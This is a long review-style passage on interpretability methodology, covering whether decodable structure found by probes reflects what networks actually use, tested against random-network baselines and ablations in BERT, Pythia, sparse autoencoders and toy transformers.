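Supporters of this view concede that interventions have a limited scope too. According to Lin and Liu, researchers who draw conclusions from patching assume that the outcome measure captures the behaviour of interest, that the chosen components account for all the causal routes, and that the patch does not activate a parallel route that is normally inactive. A measured effect does not confirm any of these assumptions. Joshi and colleagues add that an intervention changes how the rest of the network processes what it receives, so the effect may partly reflect where the replacement value came from or how strongly the researcher applied it. Arora gives the example of setting an activation to zero, which later layers might not process as "no information".

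Another toy network, C, shows how much can depend on these choices. It has the same two units as A and B, both equal to x, but it outputs the larger one. It makes no errors when intact. With unit 1 set to zero, it still outputs 1 when x is +1, so a researcher who tested only positive inputs would find no effect. When x is −1, it outputs 0 instead of −1, so the average squared error over both inputs is 0.5.

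The outcome measure matters just as much. Suppose the researcher checks only whether the output is above zero and counts anything else as a "negative" answer. Network C still gets every answer right with unit 1 set to zero, so the ablation seems to do nothing. But if the researcher instead gives unit 1 its value from the opposite input, C outputs 1 when x is −1. Accuracy drops to 50%, and the average squared error is 2.

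All of these results are correct, and each is a causal effect of changing unit 1. Anyone who reports that C "relies on unit 1" therefore has to specify the inputs, the outcome measure and the replacement value. Joshi and colleagues ask authors to state such limits. In their example, a finding about English subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, an early language model, does not extend to other languages, larger models or different tasks until someone has run the experiment there.

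## The view that every finding needs a comparison network

The result of a probe or an ablation is hard to judge on its own, because the same method might give a similar result for a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should test their findings against null networks, which they know lack the mechanism in question. The simplest null network is a copy of the original with random weights. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) had already called for meaningful baselines.

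The demand for a comparison network applies to interventions as well as probes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies in which methods for finding circuits, and for matching a network to an algorithm, produced explanations of random networks. The demand also applies to the pragmatic approach, since a method can do well on a practical benchmark for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses, so a first survey of a network's units needs a comparison network only once someone treats the results as established.

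### The salmon and the random network

The paper's name comes from a 2009 study in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. fMRI tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity in thousands of small cubes called voxels. A standard analysis of the time found voxels whose signal was significantly related to the photographs.

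The salmon appeared to respond because the analysis ran so many tests. When there is no real effect, a test at the 0.05 level still gives a positive result 5% of the time, or about 500 false positives in 10,000 voxels. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each of those voxels would need a p-value below 0.000005. *Go Figure* (2025) repeated the scan with another dead fish, because the original data no longer exist, and its results matched the original's both before and after correction. It objects that people often cite the original study as proof that fMRI is unreliable, when that study argued only that researchers should correct for multiple comparisons.

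*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* produced a similar artefact in a language model by giving 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT with random weights. Some of the main axes of variation in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05 without correction. According to the paper, correction should remove these correlations, and the greater concern is results that are far enough above chance to survive correction but no better than the same method's results on a random network.

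The comparison with the salmon is misleading for those results. A dead salmon cannot see photographs, so any relation between them and its brain activity is due to chance. A random network's activations do depend on the text it receives, and if a probe can predict sentiment from those activations, sentiment is decodable from them. But the same probe's success on a trained BERT would not by itself show that BERT had *learned* to represent sentiment.

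### Four ways a finding can go wrong

The paper separates four kinds of failure. Estimation error comes from limited data, random seeds and arbitrary settings, and includes uncorrected tests like those in the salmon study. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the chosen type fits badly, as when a researcher looks for a single direction but the network arranges the property around a circle. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Finally, the measured quantity may not match the claim, as when a researcher shows that a property can be decoded from the network and reports that the network computes it.

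Ordinary statistical care reduces estimation error, and null networks expose many mismatches between the quantity measured and the claim made, but neither does much about non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deepest problem. Its example is a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher looks for a set of units that reproduces the output when all other units are set to zero, A alone works, B alone works, and so do both together. Choosing the smallest set doesn't decide between A and B, because they are interchangeable. If the researcher instead sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which rules out the explanation that only B matters. Doing the same to B rules out the explanation that only A matters.

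### How the test works

The researcher first chooses a kind of null network and a score, such as a probe's accuracy on fresh examples. The next step is to run the whole analysis on the trained network and again on each of B null networks, training a new probe each time. The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed score) ÷ (B + 1)

Suppose a probe on the trained network is 80% accurate. If probes on two of 20 random networks also reach 80%, the p-value is 3/21, or about 0.14. If none do, it is 1/21, or about 0.048, the smallest p-value possible with 20 random networks. With 100, the smallest is 1/101, or about 0.0099. The numerator and denominator are each one higher because the calculation counts the trained network too. If the trained network were no different from the 20 random ones, it would be equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the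 ranking, so it would have a 1/21 chance of coming first.

Twenty null networks are therefore just enough to test one layer chosen in advance. Searching all 12 of BERT's layers with a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/12, which takes at least 239 null networks to reach. The p-value also does not measure the size of a difference. If every random network scores about 80%, a trained network that scores 95% gets the same p-value as one that scores 80.5%.

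### What each kind of null network isolates

Random weights are only one option. Each null keeps some properties of the trained network and destroys others, so it answers its own question.

| Null | What it keeps | What a higher score for the real network suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and input text | Training added to what these supply |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | Also the learned vector for each word | The later layers learned something relevant |
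| One block of layers random | All the other trained weights | That block's learned weights contribute |
| Activations randomly rotated | Distances and angles between activations | The structure lines up with particular units |
| Labels shuffled | The trained network and its activations | The activations really are related to the labels |
| Early training checkpoint | Architecture, starting weights and early training | The structure developed later in training |

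A badly chosen baseline can make a test uninformative. If R is a rotation, h an activation and w a probe's weights, then w·h = (Rw)·(Rh), so a linear probe can do exactly as well after the rotation as before. Random rotations therefore cannot test a claim about linear decodability, but they are useful for testing a claim that single units respond to single concepts. Shuffled labels are an easier baseline to beat. They show whether a probe is merely fitting noise, but a probe on a random network can beat them too.

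Shuffling can also be too crude, since a probe might do well just because the words in a category are common or short. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probed 32 training checkpoints of Pythia-160M, a small language model, for categories from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. It shuffled labels only among words of similar frequency, length and form, so that the null probes could use the same clues. It also replaced each category with random words matched in the same way. Because it drew only 20 nulls of each type per category, it treated the results only as a check for confounds.

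Most of these tests take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that none requires retraining a language model, and that several need at most one extra run of the network over the data.

### Sentiment, grammar and geography

The paper applied its test to three probing tasks, with 20 random null networks for each. The first task used 1,000 sentences from film reviews. For each layer of BERT, a linear probe used the average activation across the sentence to predict whether the review was positive. Every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the null networks, though BERT's advantage over them grew in the later layers. With only 20 null networks, a layer has to beat all of them to be significant, because beating 19 gives a p-value of 0.095. The result therefore doesn't rule out that training made sentiment easier to decode.

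The second task was part-of-speech tagging on 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks, although every layer did much better than a baseline that always guesses the most common tag. The middle layers beat the random networks by much less than they beat that baseline.

For the third task, the paper probed Pythia-160M for latitude and longitude, using Gurnee and Tegmark's place names. The null networks for this task kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. R² was about 0.12 for the embeddings alone and about 0.38 at the last layer of the random networks. The paper calls this a decrease, but its figures show an increase. The trained network did slightly better, and by the final layers its lead was about 25 times the standard deviation among the random networks. A small lead can be such a large multiple because random networks of the same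 design have very similar scores. The test supports the claim that the trained layers make geography easier to read off. It doesn't show whether the model represents coordinates themselves or mainly which country a place is in, as Barenholtz's results suggest for most of Llama-2's score.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders face a similar problem, because people judge them largely by whether their features are recognisable. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

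- the trained model;
- the model at "step 0", with the random weights it had before training;
- a model with every weight redrawn at random, matching the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place;
- a control, which was the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each word's embedding, so that the same word had a different vector every time it occurred.

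Each autoencoder was trained on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Its dictionary had 64 times as many features as the activation had dimensions, with 32 features active at a time. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters described each of 100 features per autoencoder, using passages that activated the feature. The model was then given passages with some words marked, and used the description to judge whether those words were the ones that activated the feature. The score, AUROC, is the probability that the model rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

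In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The random versions did noticeably worse in the smallest model, but the gap narrowed as model size increased. The random versions were also closer to the trained model than to the control in how accurately the autoencoder reconstructed their activations. The redrawn versions were more like the trained model than step 0 was, perhaps because their weights were the right size. The loss when reconstructed activations replace the originals, a common measure, was not useful here because a random network predicts words very poorly with or without the replacement.

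High description scores like those Cunningham and colleagues reported are therefore possible even if the language model has learned nothing. The scores also seem insensitive to the quality of the autoencoder. When Heap and colleagues trained deliberately poor autoencoders, with very small dictionaries and only four active features, reconstruction got much worse but the description scores barely changed.

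A simple measure of how many different tokens activate a feature did separate the networks. If pₜ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, its entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ ln pₜ

A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over four tokens has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39. Entropy rose through the layers in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. For example, one feature at step 0 was active on the word "trainers" whether the passage was about a tennis club, medical simulators or running shoes. Features active on many tokens usually had poor descriptions in the random networks, but some in the trained model matched their descriptions well. Heap and colleagues regard entropy as a preliminary measure of abstractness, and they don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing the network learned in training.

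Their result may also be specific to language. They note that in earlier work on chess, sparse autoencoders were far better at extracting meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Single words already carry meaning in a text, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork depends on how several pieces are arranged.

### Randomising the tool instead of the network

A good score may also come more from the autoencoder itself than from the directions it learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model, usually Gemma-2-2B, and randomized parts of the autoencoder. One baseline fixed the feature directions at random values, another fixed the weights that determine when a feature is active, and a third let the directions move only slightly from random starting points.

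| Measure | Restricted baselines | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting concepts from single features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last measure matters to anyone who trusts only interventions, because it involves changing features and observing the model's output. It did not favour the learned features.

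In the baseline that lets directions move, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A unit vector can do that and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. So this baseline could have learned a good deal, and its success doesn't show that random directions are as good as learned ones.

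A test on artificial data avoids this problem because the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. All four autoencoder designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%.

### Why an untrained network has structure

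The control used by Heap and colleagues suggests that random networks score well mainly because they still give each word the same starting vector every time. When the control removed that consistency, scores fell to chance. Many probes can succeed using word identity alone. Suppose random weights happen to give "great" the vector (0.8, −0.3) and "awful" the vector (−0.1, 0.9). A probe with weights (1, −1) scores the first at 1.1 and the second at −1.0, so it detects sentiment even though the network has never learned what either word means. Averaging over a sentence gives a rough count of positive and negative words.

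Random layers can preserve such information. Text is sparse, meaning that any passage involves only a few of the many things people write about. If z lists the few active features and a matrix D packs them into an activation x = Dz, then multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z, so the same sparse features remain, in new directions. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can add sparse structure. When they passed plain random noise through an untrained two-layer network, a sparse autoencoder could compress the output almost as easily as the output from truly sparse data. They leave open whether preserving structure or adding it matters more in transformers.

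A network's architecture can produce patterns without any training. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, gave untrained transformers thousands of sequences of random tokens and recorded which next token each network rated most likely. One version of GPT-2 with 1.2 billion parameters predicted the same token for 10.2% of sequences, whereas an even spread over its roughly 50,000 tokens would give each about 0.002%. The effect was far weaker in a small network built like Llama-2, where the most frequently predicted token accounted for only 0.06–0.09% of sequences.

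They trace the bias to two steps. Common activation functions suppress negative values but let positive ones through, so their average output is above zero and each layer pushes every input in a shared direction. Attention then averages over the tokens in a sequence, which removes some of their differences. Which token the network favours depends on its random starting weights, and enough of the bias survives training to identify which starting weights a model had. A pattern in a trained network can therefore predate its training. A researcher who compares the trained network with just one random network might also mistake that random network's quirks for a general baseline.

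Some analyses find no structure in untrained networks. *Perturbation* (2026) measured how far a change made for one item transferred to others in seven randomly initialized copies of RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT. Among items with no tokens in common, the pattern of transfer was no more consistent between copies than expected by chance (p = 0.72). This fits the idea that shared tokens are the main source of structure, but the test looked for patterns common to all seven copies, so it would miss biases specific to one.

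If random networks supply word identity, trained networks should outperform them on properties that depend on word order. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, tested one such property, who did what to whom. "The dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog" contain the same words, so a network has to combine information from different positions to tell them apart. They trained four small transformers on Wikipedia, froze the layers, and then trained only the embeddings and a linear output to pick out the answer to questions such as "Who took a walk?" For comparison, they did the same with random layers. They also fine-tuned every weight to see how well each network could do. They scored the answers by F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer as a percentage.

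| Parameters, excluding embeddings | Random layers | Frozen trained layers | All weights fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 |

The gap between random and frozen layers was many times the variation between random seeds. Griffiths and Musolesi reserve the word "emergent" for what the trained layers add beyond random ones. Their summary score is (frozen − random) ÷ (fine-tuned − random). For the largest network, it is 18.6/39.7, or 0.47, compared with 0.60 for the smallest. Training on Wikipedia contributed more in the larger network, but the score fell because the gain from fine-tuning grew even faster.

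### What the comparison leaves open

The result of comparing a trained network with a random one can depend on the choice of score. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues reported that methods for highlighting the important pixels in an image gave similar results for trained and random image classifiers. *A Note about* (2018) replied that the results looked similar because the analysis ignored whether a pixel counted for or against the answer and, for one method, included pixels whose importance was zero by construction. With both choices corrected, that method's results for the two networks were uncorrelated. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* also warns against using comparison with random networks as the main criterion for keeping or rejecting an explanation method. It found that this test ranks methods differently from tests of how faithfully they reflect a model's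 output.

Even with a sound score, beating a random network is "a low bar", as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself says. It shows that the trained weights affected the structure, but the structure could still be a by-product that no later layer uses. It also doesn't show which feature of training was responsible. That would take a comparison with a network trained on another objective.

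Failing to beat a random network is just as easy to misread, because a network can rely on structure that random networks also have. Network A from the earlier example has two units, both equal to its input x, and relies completely on unit 1, whose value it outputs. With random weights, each unit would be x multiplied by some random number, and a probe could still recover x perfectly. All 20 null scores would equal the observed one, so p would be 21/21, or 1.

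BERT's final layer may be a real example of this. Part of speech was not significantly easier to decode there than in random networks, yet Elazar and colleagues had found that word prediction depends heavily on the directions in that layer that carry part of speech. The two experiments used different data, and removing those directions probably also removed some information about which word was present. A random network passes along that kind of information without training, and a trained network may still depend on it.

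## Does strong structure predict reliance?

Strong structure does not guarantee use, as networks A and B showed, but it could still make use more likely. How much more depends on how often equally strong structure turns up where the network does not use it:

odds of use, given strong structure = odds of use beforehand × P(strong | used) ÷ P(strong | unused)

Suppose a network uses 20% of the properties a researcher might look for, and a probe scores very well on 90% of those. If the probe also scores very well on 10% of the unused properties, then a very good score raises the chance that the network uses the property, from 20% to 69%. If it scores very well on 60% of the unused ones, the chance rises only to 27%.

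### Decoding a property that the task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on tasks where a chosen property could not help, then checked whether a probe could still find it. The main task was natural language inference, in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. From a standard set of 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help the network choose an answer.

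They then trained a probe to tell from the network's summary of a sentence whether the main verb was past or present. The probe's training and test sentences used different verbs, so it could not succeed by memorising verbs. Guessing would give 50%. Across four network designs, the probe scored between 78.4% and 82.8%. On networks trained on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses, it scored between 80.4% and 82.9%. For each design, the two scores differed by at most two points.

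Much of this information came from the word embeddings, which had been trained separately on a large body of text. When the networks started with random embeddings instead, the probe scored 61–63% after past-tense training and 61–64% after mixed training. The property was now much harder to decode, but the probe's accuracy still barely depended on whether the property was useful for the task.

The networks trained on mixed tenses may not have needed tense much either, so the experiment does not clearly compare used with unused information. Ravichander and colleagues also did not remove tense from any network. Training on only past-tense sentences would not encourage a network to use tense or to become insensitive to it, so its answers might still change if someone altered the directions that encode tense. The experiment does show that 80% accuracy is not evidence that the task required the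 property.

In a second experiment, which used no natural language, the network's task was to determine whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a c into half the strings at random, and a probe could detect the c well above chance although it was irrelevant to the task. The probe did worse on networks with fewer units, while accuracy on the main task stayed the same. This gives the capacity argument some support, since smaller networks seem to keep less of the information they don't need. But the networks people usually study have plenty of capacity.

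### Units that respond to one class

For single units, a common measure of strength is the selectivity index, which Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μmax − μrest) ÷ (μmax + μrest)

Here μmax is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μrest is its average over all the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on dogs and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. The index is 1 for a unit that is active for only one class and 0 for a unit with the same average for every class.

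Morcos and colleagues set each unit to zero in turn and measured the change in test loss. They then compared the units' ranking by selectivity with their ranking by ablation effect, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.095 for a network that classifies handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), so selectivity was almost no guide to importance. It was −0.428 for a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10), so the more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of that negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. Selective units were also no more important than others in a much larger network trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

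The index is low for a unit that carries a little information about every class, so Morcos and colleagues repeated the analysis with mutual information, which also captures that kind of information, and got similar results. They suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying such units to understand a network may mislead researchers.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that removing a unit can greatly lower accuracy on some classes while barely changing the average. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and one of its units responded to beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfall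 scenes by 50 points.

Both numbers can be true because overall accuracy is the average over 365 classes, each with the same number of test images. A loss of 23 points on one class therefore lowers overall accuracy by 23/365, or 0.06 points. Even if removing a unit cut accuracy on one class from 100% to zero, without affecting the other classes, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.27 points.

For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 percentage points. That figure needs a control, because a search for the worst of 365 classes will find some large losses by chance, and 10 points is only 20 of the 200 test images in a class. Zhou and colleagues therefore rotated the layer's activations at random and removed directions in the new coordinates. The worst-hit classes lost less accuracy than when they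 removed real units. They could also predict, to some extent, which class would lose the most accuracy when a unit was removed. A simple classifier, trained on three networks to predict this class from the unit's selectivity for each class, was right for 38% of the units in two other networks.

The two results are compatible because they concern different measures of damage. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selectivity is a poor predictor of the loss of overall accuracy, but found that it predicts the largest loss on any one class reasonably well. If the network uses a unit that responds only to beds to recognise bedrooms, removing that unit should have little effect on other classes, such as bridges, so the average loss should be small. This does not fully explain the −0.428, however. Averaging over ten classes shrinks a loss on one class only tenfold, and Zhou and colleagues did not re-examine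 the CIFAR-10 network.

For anyone planning an ablation, the lesson is to derive the outcome measure from the structure. If a unit seems to detect beds, the test is accuracy on bedrooms, and the researcher should choose it before seeing which classes suffer. (Whether a network could do as well without any selective units is a separate question, which requires training one.)

### Strong structure that is not active

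Removing one unit at a time may also be too small a change to reveal much. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) removed groups of units from four well-known image classifiers. For a given class, they divided each layer's units into 16 equal groups according to selectivity, here the plain difference between a unit's average activation for the class and for other images, and average activation over all images. They trained a probe on each group to recognise the class. Separately, they set each group's activations to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of 1,000 classes.

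The probes did best on groups that were strongly selective, whether for the class or against it. A unit that is active for everything except bookcases, for example, helps a probe recognise a bookcase. But removing the groups selective against a class didn't affect the network's ability to identify it. The large losses came mainly from removing the group that was both the most selective and the most active. In one layer of AlexNet, removing that group lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places. For the junco, a small bird, removing any one group in any layer lowered the class by at most 60 places. The pattern was less clear in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, where other groups mattered too.

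Part of this result follows from the method. Hayne and colleagues tested each ablation on images of the class in question, and a unit selective against bookcases is already close to zero when the image shows a bookcase. Setting it to zero then changes almost nothing, even if the network uses the unit's low activation as evidence of a bookcase. So the test is good evidence that selective, active units matter, but weak evidence that the network doesn't use the others.

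Activity also matters in a language model. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, using factual statements and instructions to answer deceptively. They broke the activation down into sparse autoencoder features and ranked the features by |w·dᵢ|, where w is the probe's weights and dᵢ is the feature's direction. They also ranked the features by an estimate of how much a small change in each would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

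Tiwari and colleagues then ablated features from each group. Removing features high in both rankings changed the model's answer on 13–27% of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing features high only in the probe's ranking changed the answer on 6%, and removing random features changed it on 1%. When they ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap between the first two groups was smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%, with random features still at 1%.

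These results are less damaging to probes than the title suggests. The second ranking was designed to find features that affect the output, so its success is unsurprising. Features that only the probe weighted heavily still had several times the effect of random ones, so closeness to the probe's direction does predict some effect on the output. Taking a feature's activity into account improves the prediction. Ablating feature i means subtracting fᵢdᵢ, where fᵢ is how active the feature is, so ablating a rarely active feature can rarely make a difference. Tiwari and colleagues found that ablating the 16 features that contributed most to the probe's score changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 features closest to the probe's direction.

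### Syntax in 32 language models

Another way to test the link is to compare whole networks. If language models use the grammatical structure that probes find in them, one might expect the models with the most decodable structure to be the best at grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) checked this in 32 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters.

Their main probe looks for a sentence's grammatical tree, in which links join each word to the word it depends on. If hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations for two words and dᵢⱼ is the number of links between them in the tree, the probe learns a matrix B such that

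‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ dᵢⱼ

Its score is the share of true links it recovers. To measure behaviour, Agarwal and colleagues used BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

They then fitted a straight line predicting each model's BLiMP accuracy from its probe score. The slope was 0.133, so ten more points on the probe went with only 1.3 more points on BLiMP, and the relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Probe scores accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy between models (adjusted R² 0.049). Two other syntax probes did no better. Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only the agreement of words like "himself" with the noun they refer to had a significant relationship with any syntax probe. That may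 be a coincidence, because a control probe trained to recover word meanings, not grammar, significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms.

Agarwal and colleagues also checked, sentence by sentence, whether the probe had found the link that mattered most, such as the link between subject and verb, in four difficult sets of pairs. In three of the sets, for most models, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong only about 40–60% of the time. We would expect much the same figure if their successes were unrelated. For example, if the probe were right on 70% of sentences and the model on 60%, they would match on 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54%.

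This is good evidence against ranking models by their probe scores. It is weaker evidence about whether any one model uses syntax, because Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on the models. All 32 models could depend on grammatical trees but store them in different forms, some of which are easier for a linear probe to recover. Earlier work on BERT found a similar mismatch within a single model, where some easily decoded properties mattered to word prediction and others did not.

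### The right information in the wrong layer

Decodability and use can also diverge from one layer to the next. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer that counts up to ten black shapes in an image. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and keeps separate activations for each. An additional position, the CLS token, collects information from the patches for the final answer. Huang and Chang trained probes to predict the total count from a single position and patched activations between images with different counts.

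| Position | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|
| Patch containing an object | Weakly decodable, patching changes the answer | Over 90% decodable, patching has no effect |
| CLS token | Over 90% decodable, patching has no effect | Over 90% decodable, patching changes the answer |

The strangest result is for objects in the middle layers. Huang and Chang took the activation of one square in an image with two objects and copied it to the same square in an image where it was the only object. The square itself was the same in both images, but the network's answer changed from one to two. So the activation carried some information about the rest of the image, though not an exact count. With more objects, copying activations moved the answer in the right direction but did not always restore the full total. A probe trained to give the exact total could easily miss this information.

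The final layers are easier to understand, because a patch can affect the answer only if attention carries its information to the CLS token. After the last such transfer, the patches can contain a perfect count that cannot reach the output. In the middle layers, later attention may still overwrite whatever the researcher inserts into the CLS token. Huang and Chang propose roughly this account but call it preliminary. They tested 20 pairs of images on one network.

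A probe's accuracy can also be too uniform across layers to show which ones the network relies on. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe was 100% accurate at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text, but that intervening on one layer at a time mattered by far the most at layer 5.

### A Sudoku network where the two agree

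The best case for taking structure seriously comes from Kniazev and Fijalkow's *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026). They trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step Sudoku solutions until it solved 97.5% of new puzzles. In the middle layers, probes for whether a digit was already present in a given row, column or box were perfect. These facts determine which digits are still allowed in a cell. Probes for the digit in each cell reached only about 80% accuracy.

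In the last layer, Kniazev and Fijalkow found 91 units that each seemed to belong to one cell, because the unit was strongly active when only one digit remained possible there and inactive otherwise. Each of the 81 cells had one or two of these units. If the network used them as their activity suggested, removing a cell's units should stop it from filling that cell but not the others.

To test this, they took 1,000 boards on which two cells were each down to one possible digit. On each board, they took the units for the cell the network was about to fill and replaced their activations with their averages. The correct digit's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) fell by 11.4, and its probability fell by 0.59. A logit drop of 11.4 divides the correct digit's odds relative to any unaffected alternative by about 90,000. The logit for the second cell rose by only 0.66. The second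 cell is an unusually good control because it was on the same board, in the same run, and also had only one possible digit.

The network relies on these units to determine which cell to fill next, but not which digit goes in it. Before the last layer's units acted, the correct digit already ranked first among the nine for its cell in 98.8% of cases, and each unit raised the scores of all nine digits about equally.

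Attention heads in the middle layers gave similar results. One head attended mainly to the bottom three rows. Replacing this head's output with its average raised the logits of illegal digits by 1.69 in those rows and lowered them by 0.22 in comparable rows elsewhere.

The evidence for the row, column and box directions is less clear. When Kniazev and Fijalkow altered three of them to indicate that a digit was already present, the network's first choice changed in about 99% of cases at most layers. But the same change worked nearly as often in the earliest layers, where their other tests suggest that this representation has not yet formed. Showing how much of the early effect is specific to the Sudoku rules would require a matching change along random directions.

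### Counting brackets

Two studies of brackets seem to contradict each other about depth, the number of brackets still open. Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025) found by probing that small transformers track depth, but their study, *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, was descriptive. Singh (2026) added the ablation in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*.

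Singh's strings contained up to eight kinds of bracket. Each kind had to balance on its own, but different kinds could cross, as in "( [ ) ]". A one-layer transformer learned to predict which symbols could come next. Singh trained a probe to predict the depth for one kind of bracket, took the main direction from the probe's weights, and removed it from the transformer's final activations. With six kinds of bracket, the share of strings on which every prediction was correct fell to nearly zero. Removing random directions had no effect.

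The share of strings with every position correct is a strict measure. If errors were independent, a network that is right at 95% of positions would get only 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of 50-symbol strings entirely right. Accuracy per position also fell, but less sharply.

The task and the method made agreement likely. A closing bracket is allowed only if the depth for its kind is above zero, so the correct answer depends directly on depth. Singh also made the change after the transformer had finished, when only one linear layer remained before the output, so any depth information this layer used had to be in a form that a linear probe could find. The experiment therefore shows that the last step relies on depth, but not that the transformer needs this direction for its earlier computation, as Singh concludes.

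Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, got the opposite result with brackets that had to nest properly, so that "( [ ) ]" was not allowed. A probe could also decode depth from their two-layer transformers, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true values. Removing the depth information had almost no effect on whether the network closed the right kind of bracket. But blocking attention from the closing position to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection.

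The studies scored different answers. In Sharma and colleagues' task, the kind of bracket that comes next depends on the most recent one still open, however many others are open behind it. In Singh's task, whether a closing bracket is allowed depends on whether the depth is zero. Depth was decodable in both, and the networks relied on it where the scored answer depended on it. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) fits this pattern. When it removed a representation of the whole stack (which brackets are open and in what order) from eight components at once, accuracy on closing brackets fell to 37%.

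Sharma and colleagues' negative result may also be narrower than it looks. They probed the activations after the final layer, by which point the network had already attended to the matching bracket. When they removed the probes' directions from the vectors that determine where attention goes, attention to the correct bracket fell from nearly 1 by 0.78 to 0.89. Some of that drop could be general disruption, since they removed between 8 and 32 dimensions, and removing even 8 random dimensions from the residual stream was very damaging. Still, the network might use this structure earlier than the first ablation could detect.

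### What would settle the question

In the cases where the network uses the structure found in it, four conditions hold: the correct output depends on the property, the researchers measured an output that the property should affect, the structure was active on the inputs they tested, and it still had a route to the output. A high probe score does not guarantee any of these conditions. The bed detector meets all four when the test is on bedrooms, but not when the test is overall accuracy. Tense in the past-tense task does not meet the first condition, and the count in the final-layer patches does not meet the last.

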